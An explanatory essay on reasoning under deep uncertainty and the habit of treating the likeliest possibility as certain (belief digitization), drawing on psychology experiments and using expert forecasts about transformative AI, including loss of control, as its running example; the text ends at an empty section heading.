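# Keeping several possibilities open under deep uncertainty, with transformative AI as the main case

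## What is deep uncertainty, and what does it mean to settle too early?

People face deep uncertainty when they do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how probable its possible outcomes are, or how to value those outcomes. Policy analysts use the term for decisions that will last for decades, such as those about reservoirs, coastal defences and energy systems. It also fits the debate over transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. There is no long record of similar cases from which to estimate probabilities, and experts disagree about how AI would change society as well as how likely each outcome is. People settle too early when they commit to one account of the future and stop giving weight to the others before the evidence warrants it.

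Predictions about advanced AI differ widely. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) asked two researchers how likely an intelligence explosion is before 2029, meaning a burst of AI-driven AI research that yields systems more competent than any human expert. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind put the chance at around 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put it above 50%. In an interview eleven days earlier, published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gave a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, AI able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also call advanced AI transformative, but they expect the speed of human and organisational change to set the pace. Taking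 a position between these views may not help. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that a middle ground between their view and Kokotajlo's is hard to find, and that people committed to one worldview have trouble understanding another.

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gives about a 50% chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone. The figure is rough, and Irving uses it to convey that several of the most basic debates remain open. Irving thinks they will probably stay open until it is too late to change course, so governments, companies and everyone else will have to act without the answers.

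### Known odds, unknown odds and no agreed model

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) sorted probability judgments by their basis. The chance of rolling a six follows from the symmetry of the die. The chance that a building will burn comes from records of many buildings. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can use neither method, because the situation is nearly unique. The manufacturer will still form an estimate, and may also estimate how far to trust it.

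Knight reserved "risk" for the measurable cases and "uncertainty" for the rest. The difference matters in business because a firm can treat a measurable loss as an ordinary cost. A champagne producer who knows what share of the bottles will burst adds the loss to the price, but nobody can do that for a one-off event.

Not knowing the odds does not by itself make uncertainty deep. Knight imagined two people in front of an urn of red and black balls. One knows that there are three red balls for every black one, while the other knows only that the urn holds both colours. If forced to bet, the second person would have to treat the colours as equally likely, but they still understand the situation correctly and could soon learn the proportion by drawing balls. Under deep uncertainty, people also disagree about what kind of situation they are in.

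John Maynard Keynes addressed a related problem in the same year. In a passage from the *Treatise on Probability* (1921), reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*, he argued that many probabilities have no numerical value and that some pairs of probabilities cannot even be ranked. In *The General Theory of Employment*, Keynes (1937) gave as examples of uncertain matters the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead and the obsolescence of a new invention, about which "we simply do not know." He did not count roulette as uncertain in this sense, and he considered the weather only moderately uncertain.

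The modern definition is broader than either. RAND, an American policy research institute that did much to develop the field, defines deep uncertainty on its page *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* as a situation where experts or stakeholders do not know or cannot agree on at least one of three things: the conceptual models that relate the main forces in a system, the probability distributions for its key variables, and how to weigh and value the outcomes. The philosopher Casey Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, adds the actions that are or will be available. Disagreement alone is enough, so a minister faces deep uncertainty when two expert advisers are each certain but contradict each other.

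The dispute between Erdil and Kokotajlo meets all of RAND's conditions. They disagree about both probabilities and models. Erdil traces the gap to the "software-only singularity". This is the idea that better AIs could keep finding more efficient ways to use a fixed stock of computing power and data, with each gain speeding up the next, for many orders of magnitude before the process stalls. Erdil thinks the evidence for such a loop is too weak to justify high credence. Patel also asked the two whether superintelligent AIs would be more like descendants or like invaders, which is partly a question of values.

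RAND's analysts conclude that the habit of predicting first and then acting on the prediction leads to overconfidence. Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that advice in the form of predictions can also undermine trust, because under deep uncertainty both the experts and the people they advise are sure to be surprised.

### Credence, evidence and Bayes' rule

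People can still have credences, or degrees of belief, under deep uncertainty. A credence is usually given as a number from 0 to 1; Erdil's credence in an intelligence explosion before 2029 is about 0.2. Knight emphasised unmeasurable uncertainty, but he also observed that people express their opinions as fractions and feel towards them as they would towards any other probability. Some philosophers would rather use a set of probabilities than one number. A prior is the credence someone holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account. The philosopher Dan Williams, who is sceptical of imminent superintelligence, starts from a low prior in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), reasoning that "crazy things rarely happen".

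Evidence then shifts the prior, and the size of the shift depends on the likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if a rival is true. Bayes' rule has its simplest form when one states credences as odds. For hypotheses *H* and *K* and evidence *E*:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(K \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(K)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid K)}$$

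The new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio. Even striking evidence leaves the odds unchanged if it is equally probable under both hypotheses, because its likelihood ratio is then 1.

Williams cites a finding from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate, and AI itself probably accounts for most of the current acceleration. Suppose, purely for illustration, that such a finding has probability 0.6 if an intelligence explosion is coming before 2029 and 0.2 if it is not, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. Before hearing the news, one person gives the explosion a probability of 0.20 and another gives it 0.60. The first person's odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of 0.43. The second person's rise from 3:2 to 9:2, a probability of 0.82. Both now think the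 explosion is much more likely, but the gap between them has barely changed, from 0.40 to 0.39.

More evidence of the same strength would eventually bring them together if they agreed on how strong it was, but under deep uncertainty they may not. A person who thinks that AI can speed up research for a while and then run into diminishing returns would consider the METR finding almost as likely without an explosion as with one, say 0.5 without and 0.6 with. The likelihood ratio is then 1.2, which raises a credence of 0.20 only to 0.23. People who disagree about the model will also disagree about the likelihoods, so the rule, though correct, cannot resolve their disagreement.

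### Hypotheses, scenarios and a running example

A hypothesis is a claim about how things are or will be that competes with other such claims. The running example divides the possible futures of AI into four hypotheses. Their credences are illustrative and don't come from a survey or model. Irving, for one, would find the third credence far too low.

| Hypothesis | Illustrative credence |
|---|---|
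| Gradual change: AI transforms society over decades, at the pace of people and organisations | 0.40 |
| Fast change, humans in control: the transformation takes a few years, and people can still direct and stop the AI systems | 0.30 |
| Fast change, control lost: the transformation takes a few years, and people can no longer do so | 0.15 |
| Something not on the list | 0.15 |

Gradual change is the most likely possibility on the list, but it is still more likely to be false than true. Its lead also depends on how the possibilities are divided. If the two kinds of fast change are merged, their combined credence is 0.45, which is higher than the credence in gradual change. Two people with identical credences can therefore name different possibilities as the most likely if one asks only how fast change will be and the other also asks who is in control.

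The last row is the catch-all hypothesis, the claim that the truth is something nobody has listed. Helgeson points out that a standard decision model needs a complete list of possible states, and for a subject like this one, only a catch-all can complete it. Knight allowed for something similar, events "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgment. Omitting more ordinary possibilities also does damage. Most forecasts of passenger numbers for the Channel Tunnel left out competition from low-cost airlines, and traffic was still below their predictions twenty years after the tunnel opened in 1994. A catch-all's probability is hard to update because no one can say what evidence the hypothesis predicts.

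A scenario is a specific course of events through which a hypothesis could play out. It is always more specific than the hypothesis, so it can never be more probable. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo wrote with colleagues, is a scenario. If its main events happen two years late or at a different company, the scenario is false, but the hypothesis of fast change may still be true. Suppose that a story of lost control adds five details to a bare hypothesis with probability 0.15, and that each detail has a probability of 0.8 given everything before it. All five details come true together with probability 0.33, so the story has a probability of 0.15 × 0.33, or about 0.05. Christiano also described a concrete scenario to Patel, but the 1 in 3 is the probability of the general claim, and any particular route to it must be less probable.

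Readers who confuse a hypothesis with a scenario that illustrates it may give it too much credence because they find the scenario convincing, or reject the hypothesis because one step in the scenario is implausible.

### Three ways of settling

In the running example, someone who "settles on" gradual change might stop believing that the other hypotheses could be true, leave them out of later reasoning, or commit to a course of action that suits gradual change.

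Dropping possibilities from belief means giving them zero credence or no longer thinking about them. Doing so before the evidence warrants it is premature closure. Under Bayes' rule, no later evidence can revive a hypothesis with zero credence, because zero times any likelihood ratio is zero. Evidence can still raise a small credence. Williams recalls a 2022 forecasting tournament in which superforecasters, people with a proven record of prediction, gave a 2.3% chance to an AI system scoring a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It happened in July 2025. One such surprise doesn't show that anyone reasoned badly, and a forecaster at 2.3% could at least update as signs of progress appeared.

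Closing a question can also be reasonable. The philosopher Isaac Levi, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, distinguished what a person takes for granted from what they assign a credence to. All reasoning under uncertainty has to take some things for granted. Engineers who model the load on a bridge can do this with the basic physics of rigid bodies because they have enough evidence for it, but nobody has comparable evidence about the pace of AI.

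Leaving alternatives out of later inferences is harder to notice, because the stated credences stay where they were. A person reports 0.40 for gradual change and then, when the next question comes up, reasons as if it were 1. This is belief digitization. Suppose that the next question is whether an AI law that takes five years to pass will arrive in time to matter, and that the chance is 0.9 under gradual change, 0.4 under fast change with humans in control, 0.1 if control is lost, and 0.5, for want of anything better, under the catch-all. Weighting each by its credence gives

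$$0.40 \times 0.9 + 0.30 \times 0.4 + 0.15 \times 0.1 + 0.15 \times 0.5 = 0.57$$

The person who digitizes answers 0.9.

When we calculate a probability using only the favourite hypothesis, the error is at most the total credence of the hypotheses left out. If the evidence justifies a credence of 0.99 in the favourite, the error is at most 0.01, and few people would bother to include the others. If it justifies only 0.40, the error can be as large as 0.60. Even an error of 0.01 may matter if the neglected possibility is a catastrophe, since it can be reasonable to base a decision on a 0.01 chance of losing everything.

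People can commit to one course of action without making an error of reasoning. They have to do something, and a household that buys fire insurance need not believe that the house will burn. A commitment can still be unwise, because it is hard to reverse or because waiting would have done little harm, but those are faults in the choice, not in the credences behind it. Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that society needs a workable plan now, as much at 20% as at 50%. Williams, a sceptic, writes that sceptics must accept that believers in imminent superintelligence may be right, and that this should weigh heavily on collective decisions. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) defends treating AI as a normal technology "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems that improve themselves, so his commitment includes a condition for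 reopening it.

In practice, the three occur together. Keynes thought that the need to act pushes practical people to overlook their ignorance and behave as if they had made a proper calculation. Knight thought that, once they reach a decision, people tend to reduce everything to a degree of confidence in one outcome, and "may go farther and assume that the outcome itself is a certainty".

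## Why do people act as if the likeliest possibility were certain?

Weighing several possibilities at once takes effort, and people mostly avoid it by reasoning from the one they find most plausible. Knight suspected this in 1921. Psychologists have since tested the idea by giving people competing explanations and checking that they know the one they favour may be wrong. When then asked a question whose answer depends on which explanation is true, most people answer as if the one they favour were certain. Other habits determine which possibility people find most plausible and help keep them from changing their minds.

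### Guessing the colour of a drawing

In *Predictions from Uncertain Categorizations* (1994), the psychologists Gregory Murphy and Brian Ross showed people drawings of coloured shapes by several children. Five of the drawings were triangles, and a child called Bob had drawn three of them. When asked who had drawn a new triangle, nearly everyone named Bob, with about 60% confidence. When asked to predict the triangle's colour, people looked only at the colours Bob used and ignored the 40% chance that another child had drawn it, as Johnson, Merchant and Keil recount in *Predictions from Uncertain Beliefs* (2015).

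The early studies inferred this neglect from a missing effect: changing the other children's drawings did not change the average prediction. Murphy and Ross (2010), in *Uncertainty in Category-Based Induction*, introduced a version in which each answer shows how the person arrived at it. Suppose that Federico has drawn seven squares, four striped and three black, and Cyrus has drawn four squares, all black. A new square is probably Federico's. Someone who considers only Federico will predict stripes, by four to three. Someone who weights both children by their chances of having drawn it will predict black:

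$$P(\text{black}) = \frac{7}{11} \times \frac{3}{7} + \frac{4}{11} \times 1 = \frac{7}{11} \approx 0.64$$

Only 30% of answers seemed to use both children. Of 47 participants, 22 consistently used one child and 7 consistently used both. When Murphy, Chen and Ross repeated the test in *Reasoning with uncertain categories* (2012), the share was 34%. Some people who seem to weigh both children have miscounted, so the researchers also built displays in which weighing both could not lead to that answer, and 12% chose it anyway. They estimate that about a quarter of answers actually combine the possibilities.

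### The lake and the snails

Categories might be a special case, because a drawing has exactly one author and people may be used to picking one. Johnson and colleagues therefore tried the same test with causes. In one story, juga snails make a lake lose both its sculpin fish and its crayfish. Scuta snails make it lose only the sculpin, and aspera snails only the crayfish. Crescent Lake has lost both animals, so it has either juga snails or both scuta and aspera snails. People tend to prefer explanations with one cause to those with two, and the analysis covers the 78 of 112 participants who chose the single cause in all three stories they read.

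The participants also learned how often bacteria grow under each explanation, and estimated the probability, from 0 to 100, that bacteria were growing in Crescent Lake. In the low/low condition, bacteria "occasionally" grew under either explanation. In the high/low condition, they "usually" grew with juga snails and occasionally with the other two. In the low/high condition, they occasionally grew with juga snails and usually with the other two. A person who gives any weight to the rival explanation should estimate a higher probability in the low/high condition than in the low/low one.

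The mean estimates were 50.7 for low/low, 71.7 for high/low and 48.5 for low/high. Changing the favourite's prediction from low to high raised the mean estimate by 21.0, but changing the rival's had no detectable effect.

In a second experiment by Johnson and colleagues, participants again ignored the two-snail explanation, even though they gave it a substantial probability. They were asked for the probability of each explanation before they were asked about the bacteria, and on average they gave the likelier one 65.9% and the two-snail one 34.1%. Changing what the likelier explanation predicted raised their estimates by 10.4 points. Since they considered the two-snail explanation about half as likely, changing what it predicted should have raised their estimates by about 5 points, but they fell by 0.9.

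Johnson's doctoral thesis, *Cognition as Sense-Making* (2017), reports these experiments again, along with further versions. In one, people learned that 65% of lakes with these losses have juga snails and 35% have scuta snails. In another, juga snails killed only sculpin, scuta snails killed both sculpin and crayfish, and nobody knew whether the crayfish had survived. Many people preferred juga snails as the explanation because they dislike explanations that predict something they cannot check, and those who did so consistently treated this weakly supported guess as a fact.

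| Version of the task | Low/low | High/low | Low/high |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cause or two; people pick one | 50.7 | 71.7 | 48.5 |
| One cause or two; people give each a probability | 60.2 | 70.6 | 59.3 |
| Favourite avoids an unchecked prediction | 53.4 | 60.4 | 53.0 |
| 65% and 35% of similar lakes | 54.0 | 66.6 | 55.9 |
| 65% and 35% chance for this lake | 66.0 | 71.5 | 60.7 |
| The same, with "usually" as 80% and "occasionally" as 20% | 34.3 | 64.8 | 48.0 |

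The less likely cause affected people's estimates only in the last version, Experiment 3B of the 2015 paper. Participants were given all four numbers needed for the calculation, which were the chance of each cause and the chance of bacteria given each cause. Estimates were almost 14 points higher in the low/high condition than in the low/low condition, so people do know that the less likely cause is relevant. But their estimates were still inaccurate. With a 65% chance of one snail and a 35% chance of the other, the correct answers are 20 for low/low, 59 for high/low and 41 for low/high. The average estimate in the low/low condition was 34, although the answer there is 20 whichever snail is present.

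Supplying the numbers turned a story into an arithmetic problem and also made the difference between "usually" and "occasionally" much larger. In the second experiment, participants' own estimates implied a gap of only about 9 points between the two words. The rival could have only a small effect with a gap that small, so the near-identical averages in the verbal versions are less conclusive than they seem.

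*Belief digitization* (Johnson, Merchant and Keil, 2020) extended the work to eight studies and found the same result. People acknowledged that the less likely hypothesis might be true but left it out of their predictions. They did this whether the favourite was more plausible because it was simpler, because it fit the evidence better or because the researchers gave it a higher explicit probability.

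### A government budget and a slow law

In *Belief Digitization in Economic Prediction*, Johnson and Hill (2017) told participants that a foreign leader was worried about the distribution of wealth and was considering higher public spending. Participants put the chance of an increase at 83%. They then judged how likely the US stock market was to rise, given what higher and lower spending would each do to it. The mean judgment was 28.8 when a rise was unlikely under either policy, 73.0 when it was likely only under higher spending, and 30.3 when it was likely only under lower spending. The participants' own probabilities implied 37.6 in that last case, so they seem to have given little weight to the possibility of lower spending. The pattern was similar for the shares of single companies, although there the shortfall was not statistically conclusive.

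In another version, analysts put the chance of higher spending at 70% and of lower spending at 30%, and people predicted the value of a market index three months ahead. They expected a rise of 0.33% in the low/low condition and 0.37% in the low/high condition, where the answer should have been about 1.75%. Their answers may be defensible, because a request for a single future value can be read as a request for the most likely value, which the 30% possibility barely affects. Johnson and Hill reply that the two results would be this close only if everyone had read the question that way. The defence also does not apply to the first version, in which people gave a probability.

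Participants with more investing experience did not give the less likely event noticeably more attention (the correlation was 0.02). The participants were online volunteers, so this is weak evidence about professional investors.

The same error can mislead people about AI policy. Take a law slower than the five-year one considered earlier. It has a 0.9 chance of arriving in time under gradual change, which has a credence of 0.40, and a 0.2 chance under each of the other three hypotheses. The full answer is

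$$0.40 \times 0.9 + 0.60 \times 0.2 = 0.48$$

The law is slightly more likely to come too late than in time. A legislator who digitizes answers 0.9 and sees no problem.

That legislator will also undervalue improvements. Suppose an emergency procedure would raise the law's chance of success under the other hypotheses from 0.2 to 0.5. The full answer rises to 0.66, which could justify a lot of effort. The digitized answer stays at 0.9 because it ignores those hypotheses.

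The wording of the question can reverse the answer of someone who digitizes, or treats the most likely possibility as certain. If the question is only whether change will be gradual or fast, fast change becomes the more likely possibility, and that person gives the law a chance of 0.2. Weighing all the possibilities still gives 0.48.

### One possibility at a time

Treating the most likely possibility as certain can save a lot of work. Johnson gives the example of someone who wonders whether the US central bank will raise interest rates, how Congress will respond, what the head of a large bank will do about its reserves, and whether regulators will then enforce certain rules more strictly. With two options at each of the four steps there are 16 paths, and with four options there are 256. Keeping only the most likely option at each step leaves one path. The 2020 paper identifies the bottleneck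 as people's limited ability to simulate what would happen in several hypothetical worlds.

Often the shortcut costs little. For a favourite *A* and a prediction *Z*, the error from digitizing is

$$P(Z \mid A) - P(Z) = \bigl(1 - P(A)\bigr) \times \bigl(P(Z \mid A) - P(Z \mid \text{not } A)\bigr)$$

Treating the likeliest hypothesis as certain does little harm, even when it is far from certain, if the other hypotheses lead to much the same prediction. The predictions differ for the slow law, and the error is 0.60 × 0.70, or 0.42. The four hypotheses might agree more closely on other questions, such as whether companies will spend more on computing next year, and a person could then reason from any of them.

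People also keep to one possibility even when considering the others would take almost no effort. Murphy and colleagues describe a puzzle from the psychologist Keith Stanovich. Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? More than 80% of the people Stanovich's laboratory tested said there was no way to tell, since they did not know whether Anne was married. The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Finding it takes a few seconds once one tries both possibilities.

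Murphy and colleagues also tested cases in which two children were equally likely to have drawn a figure. Three-quarters of the time, participants put the probability of the child they chose at exactly 50%. They still based about half of their predictions on that child alone. When one child's drawings were above the other's on the page, 14 of 16 participants chose the child at the top. A preference for the better-supported possibility cannot explain these results.

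People seem to consider only the possibilities they have in mind when the next question arrives. Telling participants that a figure was 67% likely to be one child's work and 33% likely to be another's did not help. Only 32% of their answers took both children into account, against 47% in the ordinary version, a difference small enough to be chance. When participants had to write down a probability for every child, the share rose from 34% to 69%. Murphy and colleagues suggest that working out a probability, unlike reading one, keeps the less likely child in working memory.

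Some people also think it is correct to reason from only the likeliest possibility. Participants who read written justifications for each method endorsed the one based on a single child in 45% of cases and the one that combined both children in 35%.

### How explaining a possibility makes it the favourite

Explanation bias can make one possibility seem the likeliest, and people may then treat it as certain. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes the first demonstration of this bias, by Lee Ross and colleagues in 1977. Participants read the clinical histories of psychiatric patients and explained why a patient might later have done something, such as committing suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps, an American volunteer programme. Although they knew the event was hypothetical, they thought it more likely after explaining it.

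Other researchers have found the effect in judgments about elections, sports matches, social theories and people's own performance. People who explained why they might succeed at an anagram task came to expect success. In one experiment, participants who had explained a social theory remained more confident in it a week later.

One account is that an explanation makes supporting arguments easy to recall, and people take that ease as a sign of probability. In 1991, the psychologist Derek Koehler proposed another account, in which a task draws attention to one claim, which he called the focal hypothesis, and people temporarily assume it is true and ask how well the evidence fits. The evidence often fits quite well, but because they are assuming the claim is true, they do not check whether a rival claim fits equally well.

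Attention can have a similar effect without any explaining. In one set of drawings that Murphy and colleagues used, Tony had drawn ten black figures and George seven, so a new black figure had a 59% chance of being Tony's and a 41% chance of being George's. The researchers asked each participant about only one child in such a pair. The average answer was 80.8% for the likelier child and 54.4% for the other, which add up to 135%. The question also influenced the next prediction, which followed the less likely child's habits in 7% of answers after a question about the likelier child and in 57% after a question about the less likely one.

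Some participants went further. When asked about a child who had drawn no figures of the relevant sort, the group put that child's chance at about 2% on average, but still based 54% of their predictions on the child's drawings. Only 20 people took part, of whom ten always relied on that child's drawings and eight never did.

Someone who has spent an afternoon explaining how people could lose control of AI may come to think that outcome is more likely, even though they have learned only that they can imagine it. Spending the afternoon explaining gradual change instead could make loss of control seem less likely.

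### How the favourite stays in front

Once people have a favourite, they tend to read new evidence in its favour. In *The Distortion of Information during Decisions* (1996), J. Edward Russo, Victoria Medvec and Margaret Meloy asked people to compare two options one attribute at a time, rating which option each attribute favoured and saying which was ahead so far. These participants rated a new attribute as more favourable to their current leader than did people who judged the same attribute without a leader. They had not yet chosen an option, so they were not defending a decision. Kurt Carlson and Russo later found the same tendency in mock jurors.

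Small distortions in how a person reads evidence compound. Suppose a person puts the odds of gradual change against fast change with humans in control at 4:3, and then meets five pieces of evidence that are equally probable under both. The odds should stay at 4:3. If the person reads each piece as favouring gradual change, the likelier possibility, by a ratio of 1.5, the odds grow to about 10:1, and a lead of 57% to 43% becomes 91% to 9%.

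Digitizing can also distort how people interpret evidence, as Dewitt, Li and colleagues (2021) found in *Categorical Belief Updating Under Uncertainty*. They told 225 people about two early-warning tests for cancer. In one version of the task, a blood test had been right in six of its seven positive reports, and a scan had been right in four of its seven negative reports. A new patient with an even chance of developing cancer then had a positive blood test and a negative scan. Participants had to say whether each test now seemed more accurate, less accurate or the same.

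The blood test and the scan should both seem slightly less accurate. A rough calculation adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each record, a standard correction for small samples. This gives the blood test an initial accuracy of 7/9, or 0.78. After the conflicting reports, the probability that the patient will develop cancer is about 0.61, so the blood test's new report counts as 0.61 of a success. Its estimated accuracy becomes 7.61/10, or 0.76. The same method lowers the scan's estimate from 0.56 to 0.54.

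Only six people lowered both estimates. A third of the participants raised their estimate for the test with the better record and lowered it for the other, which would be right if they knew that the better test was correct this time. Nearly as many (32.4%) changed neither, and most of these said it would be wrong to update before learning the truth. The two groups were almost equally sure, at about 75%, that the better test was right, but those who updated wanted to be 76% sure before crediting it, while those who did not wanted to be 84% sure. Dewitt and colleagues think both groups saw only two choices, to treat the matter as settled or to treat it as unknown.

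People who treat every conflict between two sources as a reason to trust their preferred source more risk reinforcing what they already believe. Someone who trusts benchmark results more than productivity statistics could count each disagreement between them as further evidence against the statistics, while someone with the opposite view could count it against the benchmarks. The two people would then disagree more after seeing the same evidence.

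The wish for an answer can also stop people from looking further. *Motivated Closing of the Mind* (1996), by Arie Kruglanski and Donna Webster, calls this wish the need for closure and defines it as a desire for any definite answer rather than confusion and ambiguity. People who feel it seize on early information and then freeze, holding on to the conclusion it suggested. In a 1983 experiment by Kruglanski and Tallie Freund, time pressure made participants' impressions of a person depend more on what they had heard first. The effect weakened when participants expected others to evaluate their judgments.

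Need for closure is a desire that varies with the situation and from person to person. Digitizing, or treating the likeliest possibility as certain, does not seem to require that desire. Johnson's participants had no stake in the snails, and they digitized even when the experimenter supplied the probabilities, so that they had no conclusion of their own to protect. A person can be comfortable with uncertainty and report it accurately, yet still ignore it when making the next inference.

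### Doctors who stop too soon

*Diagnostic Error in Internal Medicine* (2005), by Mark Graber, Nancy Franklin and Ruthanna Gordon, provides evidence from outside the laboratory. It analysed 100 cases in which internists had got a diagnosis wrong, drawn from autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports. Errors of thinking contributed to 74% of the cases and faults in the organisation, such as poor communication, to 65%, and many cases involved both. Lack of knowledge was rarely the problem. The most common single cause was premature closure, in which the doctor stopped considering reasonable alternatives after reaching a first diagnosis.

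These doctors were trained and the stakes were high, so the habit is not limited to volunteers answering questions about snails. But Graber and colleagues studied only errors. Doctors may stop at the first plausible diagnosis just as often when it is right, and nobody investigates those cases. The reviewers also knew how each case had ended, which makes a neglected alternative look more reasonable than it may have looked at the time. The study shows that premature closure is common in diagnostic failures, but not how often stopping early leads to one.

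### How far the findings reach

People have neglected less likely categories in many experiments, with artificial drawings and with stories about people and objects. Ross and Murphy (1996), in *Category-based predictions*, found this even when they emphasised the uncertainty in the stories. There is less evidence for causes and economic events, and most of it comes from Johnson and a few collaborators. Dewitt and colleagues, working independently, tested settings involving missiles, a witness to a road accident and cancer tests, and found that about a third of participants in each updated as if certain.

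In some tasks, people do take several possibilities into account. In *Predictions with Uncertain Categorization*, Konovalova and Le Mens (2016) showed people the levels of two hormones in blood samples from rats and mice, then asked them to predict one hormone's level from the other's in unlabelled samples. Near the boundary between the species, predictions should jump abruptly if a person considers only the likelier animal, and change smoothly if they consider both. In the first experiment, a model that combined both animals best fitted 64% of participants, against 18% for a model that used only the likelier one. In the second, a combining model best fitted 63% to 72%, depending on the condition. Each group had fewer than 30 people, but the results are hard to reconcile with a fixed inability to combine possibilities. A compromise may feel more natural when the answer is a quantity on a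 continuous scale than when it is a choice between distinct options, such as stripes and black.

Konovalova and Le Mens also point out a weakness in the drawing tasks. Someone who ignores the children and counts black squares gets the same answer as someone who weights each child correctly, so some participants who seem to weigh hypotheses may not be doing so.

People may also consider more possibilities when the stakes are high. Johnson and Hill cite an experiment by Jun Zhu and Murphy in which people were more likely to use several categories when the categories were dangerous. If that carries over to AI, people may be less likely to neglect a rival hypothesis when it involves catastrophe.

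Digitizing also differs from general overconfidence. In *Cognitive uncertainty* (2023), the economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber describe how people surveyed on subjects such as inflation and share prices often overestimate low probabilities and underestimate high ones, so their answers cluster towards the middle. A person can give such moderate answers and still digitize, so checking whether their stated probabilities are too extreme will not detect the habit.

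The snail and stock market experiments used volunteers from Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, and many of the experiments with drawings used students. Participants spent minutes on questions they had no stake in. The longest forecast in the economic studies was for three months. Professional forecasters who consider AI over years have more time, and colleagues to challenge them, which could reduce the error. But they also have to follow longer chains of inference, and nobody gives them the four numbers that made participants consider the rival snail.

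## Which exercises make people consider alternatives, and do they work?

Scientists, psychologists and intelligence services have devised exercises that make people work on more than one possibility. Researchers have tested several of them, often by checking whether people became less confident. Lower confidence improves a judgment only if the person was overconfident, so the tests are most useful when the researchers knew the right answer.

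### Several hypotheses from the start

In *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890), the American geologist Thomas Chamberlin argued that investigators form bad theories because they grow fond of their own explanations, as parents do of their children. They then notice the facts that fit and neglect the rest. Chamberlin called an explanation held in this way a ruling theory. Treating it as only a working hypothesis helps, but an investigator can easily grow fond of it and let it become a ruling theory again. Chamberlin therefore told investigators to develop every reasonable explanation at the outset, so that they would not favour a single one.

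Chamberlin also expected the method to make research more thorough, because each hypothesis suggests its own tests, and to help investigators notice when several causes act together. Geologists were then arguing over whether rivers, glaciers or a sinking of the earth's crust had made the basins of the Great Lakes. Chamberlin thought all three had contributed and that the problem was to work out how much each had done. Some hypotheses about AI may also be compatible, since AI could transform software within a few years and hospitals over decades.

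Chamberlin admitted that the method has drawbacks. Parallel lines of thought are hard to put into words, and students would rather learn that glaciers scooped out the lakes than estimate how much each of three causes contributed.

John Platt's *Strong Inference* (1964) added a procedure for eliminating hypotheses. Platt, a biophysicist, told scientists to write down the alternatives, devise and run an experiment whose possible results would each exclude at least one of them, and repeat with finer versions of whatever survived. For example, after James Watson and Francis Crick proposed in 1953 that DNA has two strands, biologists could ask whether the strands separate or stay together when a cell divides. Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl showed by experiment that they separate.

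Platt insisted on ruling hypotheses out because evidence that fits one hypothesis may fit a later one just as well. But people resist having their only hypothesis ruled out, so Platt recommended Chamberlin's method.

Neither Chamberlin nor Platt ran a controlled test. Platt argued that molecular biology and high-energy physics had advanced quickly because their researchers worked this way. But he chose fields that had already succeeded, and critics have objected that his article idealised them. Those fields also had questions that a single experiment could settle. People who forecast the effects of AI can list alternatives as Chamberlin advised, but they can rarely run the experiment that Platt's procedure requires.

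Elliott and Brook (2007), in *Revisiting Chamberlin*, connect the idea with model selection, a statistical approach in which researchers compare several models using the same data instead of testing a single null hypothesis.

### Arguing against one's own answer

Psychologists can measure overconfidence by asking factual questions and comparing people's stated confidence with the share they get right. Someone is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers they give with 70% confidence are correct. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) set out to explain earlier research in which only about 75% of the answers people gave with 90% confidence were correct.

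Koriat and colleagues suspected that people look mainly for evidence that supports the answer they favour. In their first experiment, 73 volunteers answered ten two-choice questions in the ordinary way. For another ten, they first wrote down every reason they could think of for and against each answer and rated its strength. They were much better calibrated on these questions, and the overconfidence that remained was mostly in answers they held with at least 90% confidence. They also got 69.7% of these questions right, compared with 62.9% of those they answered in the ordinary way.

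A second experiment, with 200 people, tested which reasons mattered. After choosing an answer, one group wrote a reason supporting it, another wrote a reason against it, and a third wrote one of each. Writing a contrary reason improved calibration. Writing a supporting reason had no effect, presumably because people think of such reasons anyway. Writing one of each produced no reliable improvement, perhaps because people who had just defended their answer tended to offer only minor qualifications as their contrary reason. Some people found contrary reasons so hard to write that they gave supporting ones instead.

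Even the successful exercise did not make people weigh both sides properly. In the first experiment, confidence correlated at 0.56 with the total strength of the reasons for the chosen answer, but at 0.03 with the strength of the reasons for the rejected answer. Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to write contrary reasons lowers confidence in general, but that people still judge each answer by the support for it.

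Asking people to be fair works less well than asking them to imagine the opposite result. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies with conflicting findings on whether it deters murder. Participants told to be as objective as possible still rated the study that agreed with them more favourably. Telling others to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result largely removed the bias. A stronger incentive to judge fairly may also help. Hirt and Markman report that Robert Schuette and Russell Fazio found no such bias in people who expected to justify their judgments to others and to see them compared with experts' judgments.

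### Explaining a second outcome

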